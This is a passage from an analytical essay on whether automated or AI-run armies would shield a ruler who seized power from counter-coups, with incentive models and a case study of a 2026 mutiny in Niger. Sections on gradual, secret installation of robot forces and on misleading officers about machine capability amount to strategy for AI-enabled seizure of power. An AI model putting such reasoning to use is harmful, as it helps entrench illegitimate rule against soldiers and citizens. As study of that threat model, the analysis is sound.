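An automated army could cause that kind of shift. Suppose that whoever rules can spend 1 unit of money a year, and that the machines would keep him in office for 30 years. Ignoring interest, a 10 per cent chance of replacing him is worth 3 units to the officers. If the machines will be ready in a year, the ruler can pay at most 1 unit before then. He can promise the rest, but the officers will have no way to collect it once he no longer needs them. If their chance of success were 2 per cent, it would be worth 0.6 units to them, and he could pay that in full before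 the machines were ready.

A slower automation programme gives a usurper more time to pay, but also gives plotters more time to prepare. An elected government might automate its army with less danger than a usurper could, because its courts could enforce later payments.

#### Gradual and secret installation

Replacing human forces with AI in small steps helps the ruler if officers don't recognise what the steps add up to. Officers who do recognise it will act before the last step, just as they would against a single large one.

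Robots with ordinary military uses would make that easier. News Anyway reports that Ukrainian developers treat each ground robot as a universal carrier for missiles or mortars as well as supplies. Officers may welcome a robot that carries water under fire because it spares their soldiers the journey. The ruler could later mount a machine gun on the same robot, and if AI were good enough, a software update could remove the need for an operator. The decisive step might then take one night, with no delivery that anybody could notice.

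A large AI force would be harder to keep fully secret, because mechanics, suppliers and customs officials would know about it. If the secret came out halfway through the replacement, officers would learn that the ruler planned to replace them and had lied about it, while most of their units were still intact.

#### Officers who misjudge the machines

Officers act on what they believe about the machines, which may be wrong. With the earlier chances of 10 per cent now and 30 per cent later, if the ruler buys a few robots, so that c = 1, the officers should still wait, because their later chance would be 15 per cent. But if they believe advertisements suggesting that c = 9, they will strike now and give up that better chance. Officers who have worked with unreliable robots may instead underestimate the machines. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions ground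 robots failed to reach their destination four times out of five. Someone with that experience might dismiss a much better system until it was too late to stop it.

The ruler would therefore like officers to think his AI forces are poor until they work, and excellent once they do, because a visible guard deters plots. Officers know this, so they have little reason to believe what he says about them at either stage.

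The model also treats the officers as a single player. Real officers have to coordinate, which makes them weaker than the model assumes. But an announced programme of replacement might help them coordinate, because it would threaten all of them at once and everybody would know the date by which they had to act.

### Automation before, during and after the seizure

The effect on human officers' chances of staging a counter-coup depends on which comes first, the machines or the new ruler.

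| When AI replaces human forces | What should happen to the risk of a counter-coup by human officers |
|---|---|
| Before the seizure | It should be low from the first day, if the new ruler controls the machines |
| During the seizure | It should rise for days or weeks, then fall if the machines work and he disarms the human units |
| After the seizure | It should stay as it was at first, rise as the machines near completion, then fall if he survives |

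#### Before the seizure

If the state has already automated its forces, few human officers remain to overthrow whoever seizes control of those forces. The previous government would have faced the risk of a pre-emptive coup while it was replacing them. A sitting president who carries out a self-coup fits this case best. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that, under current American law, it might be completely legal to program military robots to just follow the commander-in-chief.

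Premise 4 holds here, although the people who can redirect the machines are still a danger. The premise would not hold for someone who captured forces like Ukraine's in 2026, because he would inherit thousands of human operators along with the robots.

#### During the seizure

A usurper might instead reveal a secretly built force on the day he takes power, or hack some of the army's robots and use them against the rest. Officers could not have struck beforehand because they did not know of the plan. Once he acts, they know what is coming and still have their weapons, so they have more reason to strike then than at any later time.

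Much depends on how the machines perform in the first few days. A small force that takes the palace may need charging, repairs and ammunition within two days, and plotters could stop maintenance and supply crews from reaching it. If the force keeps working and the ruler uses the time to disarm nearby units, officers will probably conclude that they have missed their chance. If a robot breaks down on camera, they may think they can still act.

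#### After the seizure

Anyone who seized power with human soldiers in 2026 would still depend on them in his first months. AI might help him monitor his officers, but it would not replace them that soon, so the danger from armed men would stay about the same. The danger would rise when they learned that he planned to replace them.

Sudduth finds that rulers who took power in a coup start with a low risk of removal by another one, which suggests that such a ruler should begin replacing his forces early. If officers have a 5 per cent chance of removing him now and expect 30 per cent later, they will tolerate c = 5. Once their present chance has climbed to 15 per cent, they will tolerate only c = 1. But machines that he orders in his first month may not be ready until his third year. Officers who know the delivery date can let their strength recover and strike shortly before it, so ordering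 early does not guarantee his safety.

The ruler also has to stay in power long enough after installing the machines to benefit from them. Suppose he faces a 3 per cent risk of removal each year without machines and 0.5 per cent with them, but installing them exposes him to a one-off 10 per cent risk of a successful pre-emptive coup. For just over four years after they enter service, he is less likely to have stayed in power with the machines than without them. For a ruler whose partners are already close to moving against him, as Damiba's were within months of his taking power, even a successful programme would come too late.

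## Grievances and foreign intervention

Officers may turn on a new ruler because they expect him to replace them. Soldiers at the front may turn on him because they are still dying in a war he promised to win. On 29 August 2026, young soldiers in Niamey, the capital of Niger, rebelled against General Abdourahamane Tiani, who had taken power three years earlier. They seized an air base and attacked the palace before Tiani's guards and Russian troops defeated them. The first premise of the argument for AI-run security, that a counter-coup needs armed insiders, leaves out the insiders' motives and the foreign forces that might help either side.

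### Niger from 2023 to 2026

On 26 July 2023, Tiani's presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Barnett (2023), writing for the Hudson Institute, thought the government might have suppressed the revolt if other units had not backed the guard late that evening, after hours of uncertainty. He judged that only a major split in the army or a serious threat of outside force could then endanger the new junta.

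After the 2023 coup in Niger, ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, imposed sanctions and threatened to restore the old government by force. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Niger Dilemma*, the junta refused to give way, encouraged by the military rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso. Chatham House's *Niger coup underlines challenge to democracy across West Africa* (2023) reported that three weeks of condemnation and sanctions had not weakened the junta's determination. ECOWAS never sent troops, and it lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024. Foreign pressure may work elsewhere, but in Niger it failed during the months when a new ruler is supposedly weakest.

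The army took longer to split. Tiani had blamed Bazoum for failing to contain a jihadist insurgency, which then got worse. In *Niger's failed coup is a warning to the Sahel's military rulers* (The Conversation, 2026), Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, writes that civilian and military casualties approached 2,000 in 2025. He also describes a mutiny that year at the Termit garrison, where soldiers angry about shortages and poor living conditions detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Later a junior officer confronted General Moussa Salaou Barmou, a leading member of the junta, about how it was running the war.

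#### The rising of 29 August

Gunfire began soon after midnight at Niamey's airport, which houses Base 101 and the local headquarters of Africa Corps, a paramilitary force under Russia's defence ministry. The mutineers held the base for hours and outnumbered the presidential guards who came to retake it, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). Other mutineers tried to enter the palace, but the guard drove them back. State television went off the air for just over an hour, according to Ehigiator's *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* (2026).

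Africa Corps, which had only 200 to 300 people in the country, then joined the fight on the ground and from the air. Sources quoted in The Straits Times' *Niger, with Russia's help, regains control of key airbase after soldiers mutiny* said Russian drones killed some mutineers and at least one strike helped force a surrender. Analysts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) thought either side could have won the battle for the base until the Russians intervened. Russia's ambassador also gave Africa Corps much of the credit, but he had an obvious interest in doing so.

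Observers still disagree about what the soldiers wanted. Niger's defence ministry called the violence a "spontaneous outburst". Yvan Guichaoua, a researcher interviewed for RFI's *Niger Coup Attempt*, leans towards calling it an attempted coup, because the palace, the broadcaster and the airport are classic coup targets. Hindustan Times' *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* reports that the mutineers never made a public statement, but allAfrica's *Nigeria* describes a statement from the "Armed Forces for the Restoration of the Fatherland" announcing that Tiani was no longer head of state. The Russian newspaper Kommersant mentions an audio message in that name that spread through messaging apps and closed chats, which might explain the conflicting reports. It might also help to explain why the rising failed, since soldiers who receive a private message cannot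 be as sure that others have heard it as they could with a broadcast. State television blamed France but offered no evidence, and France routinely denies such accusations.

Even if this was an attempted coup, it came three years after Tiani took power, which is late for a counter-coup. It was still the first internal challenge on this scale under his rule.

On 11 September Tiani dismissed Barmou, by then head of the army and one of the key men he had appointed after the 2023 coup. Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026) cites an unconfirmed report that Barmou was under house arrest. The government gave no reason for the dismissal, and by early September it had not said how many soldiers it had arrested. This looks like the tightening of control that Timoneda and colleagues found after failed coups. But an article on allAfrica (2026) points out that purges work against individual conspirators, not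 against the anger of whole units, because a ruler can't dismiss a battalion that is holding the front line. The purge did not improve the war effort either. On 26 November armed men killed 13 members of the National Guard at an outpost in the west, according to AP's *Armed Group Kills 13 Soldiers in Western Niger Attack, Defense Ministry Says* (2026).

### How a war turns soldiers against a ruler

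Bell and Sudduth found in 2017 that coup attempts are about 82 per cent more likely during a civil war, which suggests that Niger is not unusual. Sudduth adds that nearly a quarter of all coup attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war. Suppose a ruler in peacetime faces a 5 per cent chance of an attempt each year, and 40 per cent of attempts succeed. His yearly risk of removal is 2 per cent. A civil war would raise the chance of an attempt to 9.1 per cent, so he would have to cut the success rate to 22 per cent to stay as safe as before. The war may not cause the whole increase, because a poor country with a divided army is prone to both civil wars and coups.

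Sudduth also examined who leads these coups. If a ruler shares responsibility for starting a war that goes badly, the danger comes mainly from middle- and lower-ranking officers outside his ruling group. They do the fighting and can end the war without taking the blame for it. His close colleagues share the blame, so they have less to gain from replacing him. A ruler with no responsibility for the war is freer to negotiate, but his colleagues may quarrel over the terms and remove him.

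During Sierra Leone's civil war, Captain Strasser and other junior officers took power in 1992. Four years later, senior members of his junta, including the chief of defence staff, overthrew him.

Niger only partly fits this theory. The rebels of August 2026 were outsiders, as Sudduth would expect if Tiani were responsible for the war, but the war began before he took power. He had commanded the guard of the presidents who fought it before him, and after three years of his own failures, front-line soldiers may not have cared who started it.

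Tiani's three years without a major internal challenge are consistent with Sudduth's finding that coup-entry leaders start with a low risk of removal by coup. Ben Hammou explains the later danger differently from Sudduth, arguing that a coup may begin with broad support and lose it as the new rulers fail to deliver results. Damiba was overthrown within about eight months over the same kind of war that Tiani faces, so the danger from angry soldiers probably depends more on events at the front than on the time since the seizure.

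#### The favoured guard

Tiani commanded the presidential guard for twelve years before his coup. The allAfrica article calls the guard one of "two armies", with the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units in the south-west lose men and run short of supplies. Guichaoua mentions a theory that the mutineers resented this difference. The guard saved Tiani in August, but the favours that kept it loyal may have helped cause the mutiny.

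Favouring one force can also make the war go worse. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, notes that promoting officers for loyalty, moving them often and keeping units from training together make a coup harder to organise, but also make it harder for the army to fight. She cites Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt's study of fighting between states from 1965 to 1999. The more an attacking state had coup-proofed its army compared with the defending state, the more soldiers it lost for each enemy soldier it killed.

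In a civil war, a ruler who moves good troops from the front to guard the palace can make a coup more likely. The front weakens, more soldiers die, and the survivors have more reason to overthrow the ruler, who then has reason to move even more troops to the palace.

### A guard from abroad

Foreign troops are one way to protect a new regime from a counter-coup. Nathaniel Powell, an analyst at Oxford Analytica, told the Los Angeles Times that a foreign anti-coup force has no local interests competing for its loyalty, and may deter plotters because it looks stronger than the national army. Africa Corps, for example, does not wait with the national officers to see which side is winning, and its soldiers have no relatives in the army. The argument for an AI guard is similar.

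A few hundred of these foreigners appear to have made a large difference in Niamey, but they did not deter the uprising, even though their headquarters stood on the base where it began. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria*, the mutineers attacked them before the government formally asked for help, so they did not enter the fight purely as a neutral reserve.

Foreign protectors also choose whom to protect for their own reasons. France and the United States both had troops in Niger in July 2023, and neither used them to rescue Bazoum. In 2026 Algeria sent Tiani four fighter jets, but Mali and Burkina Faso, his partners in an alliance that claims a joint force of 5,000, did not help in the fighting, according to The Standard's *Thwarted Niger mutiny exposes junta's Russia dependence*. Beverly Ochieng, a security analyst quoted there, says Russia's Africa Corps protects the government in order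 to maintain its own presence. If Moscow decided that another general would serve it better, Africa Corps could become the greatest threat to Tiani.

In Afghanistan, Hafizullah Amin overthrew his party leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, in September 1979 and asked the Soviet Union for troops. A Soviet battalion joined the outer guard of Amin's palace. On 27 December Soviet forces, including men from that battalion, stormed the palace and killed him, and Moscow installed his rival Babrak Karmal. Amin had ruled for little more than three months.

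The protection may also not extend beyond the capital. Africa Corps failed to prevent jihadists and separatists from taking Kidal, in northern Mali, in April 2026. Ben Hammou concludes that Russian help has protected the Sahel's juntas from challenges but done little to contain the insurgencies. An AI guard that protected only the palace would also do little to contain an insurgency.

### What machines would change

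Soldiers' resentment of low pay, grief for dead friends and envy of the guard probably drove the uprising in Niger. If AI replaced nearly all soldiers, few people would be left to hold such grievances, and the machines would not have them.

In a force of soldiers and robots, the ruler's risk of removal depends on where he puts the robots. Suppose he faces a 10 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and 40 per cent of attempts succeed, so his annual risk of removal is 4 per cent. Robots guarding the palace might halve the success rate. Robots carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded at the front might instead halve the chance of an attempt. Either would cut his risk to 2 per cent, but the second would also save soldiers' lives and spare him some failed coups. He may still choose the palace, because robot guards are visible to him and the mutinies prevented by better supplies are not.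 Front-line soldiers would then have reason to resent the robots as a new favoured guard.

A ruler who no longer fears his soldiers has less reason to deal with their complaints. The soldiers who mutinied at Termit warned the junta that its troops were short of supplies. Machines might report shortages more accurately than frightened officers do, but they would not threaten a ruler who ignored the reports. He could neglect the war for longer and lose the country to rebels instead of his army. Rebels can also attack the machines. When the Islamic State's local branch raided Niamey airport in January 2026, its targets included expensive drones.

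Economic failure would weaken a robot force more slowly than a human one. Kommersant mentions press claims that late pay contributed to the rising. Robots need no wages, but the regime would still have to pay suppliers, mechanics and power stations. Soldiers may revolt within days of a missed payment, whereas a fleet of robots would break down over weeks or months as parts ran out, unless the supplier could switch it off.

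#### When civilians refuse to cooperate

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with several thousand troops. Workers called a general strike, many senior officials refused to take orders, and the central bank would not release money to the new government. Kapp gave up after four days. He also failed because most of the army had stayed out of the coup and the Berlin police eventually turned against him. But more loyal soldiers alone would not have restarted the trains or made the central bank release money.

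Robot soldiers would have had the same difficulty. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to make strikes useless by doing the strikers' work, but that requires automating railways, power stations and government offices as well as the army. AI-run security alone could arrest strikers or force some back to work, but it could not replace all the skilled people a modern state needs.

Force can also endanger a government. Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2021), in *Tenure through Tyranny?*, used monthly data from 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006 to estimate how much repression a government would normally use against a given level of dissent. They found that governments risked a coup when their repression looked weak, but that those using much more than the normal amount were more vulnerable to revolution, as previously neutral citizens joined the opposition.

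Replacing nearly all security personnel with AI would remove the officers who might see restraint as weakness. The danger from excessive force would remain and might grow, because machines that fired without hesitation could make repression harsher. But crowds often win because soldiers refuse to shoot them, and crowds could not count on that with machines. Strikes might then be more effective than street protests.

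### Threats that need no disloyal unit

Some of these threats come from outside the state, so they are not counter-coups. In October 1983 General Hudson Austin's military council took power in Grenada, and the United States invaded six days later. The invasion did not depend on any Grenadian unit changing sides. Machines might help a small country resist, but a great power would probably have better ones. A great power might also be more willing to invade if it risked fewer of its own soldiers.

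The table assumes a ruler who has recently seized power and then replaces almost all his soldiers with machines.

| Threat | Does it need a disloyal unit? | Is it a counter-coup? | What near-total replacement would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line troops march on the palace | Yes | Yes, if they try to remove the ruler | No such troops would remain |
| Soldiers refuse to stop an uprising | Yes, though it need not attack | No, because crowds remove him | Machines that obey would make the uprising less likely to win |
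| Workers and officials refuse to cooperate | No | Not by itself | Little, while people still do the civilian work |
| Rebels capture the capital | No | No | It depends on whether the machines fight better than the soldiers did |
| A foreign army invades | No | No, unless insiders take part | It depends on which side has the stronger forces |
| An insider takes over with a foreign protector's help | No | Yes | Little, and a foreign supplier of AI could play the protector's part |
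| An insider with administrator access redirects the machines | No | Yes | Automation creates this threat |

One person's position can determine whether an event belongs in the table's third column as a counter-coup. Karmal was in exile when Moscow decided to install him, so Amin's fall was mainly a foreign invasion. If one of Amin's serving ministers had arranged the attack and then replaced him, it would have been a counter-coup even if every Afghan unit had stayed loyal. The first premise is therefore too narrow, because a plotter has to be inside the state but can use weapons from abroad or the machines that the ruler bought to protect himself.
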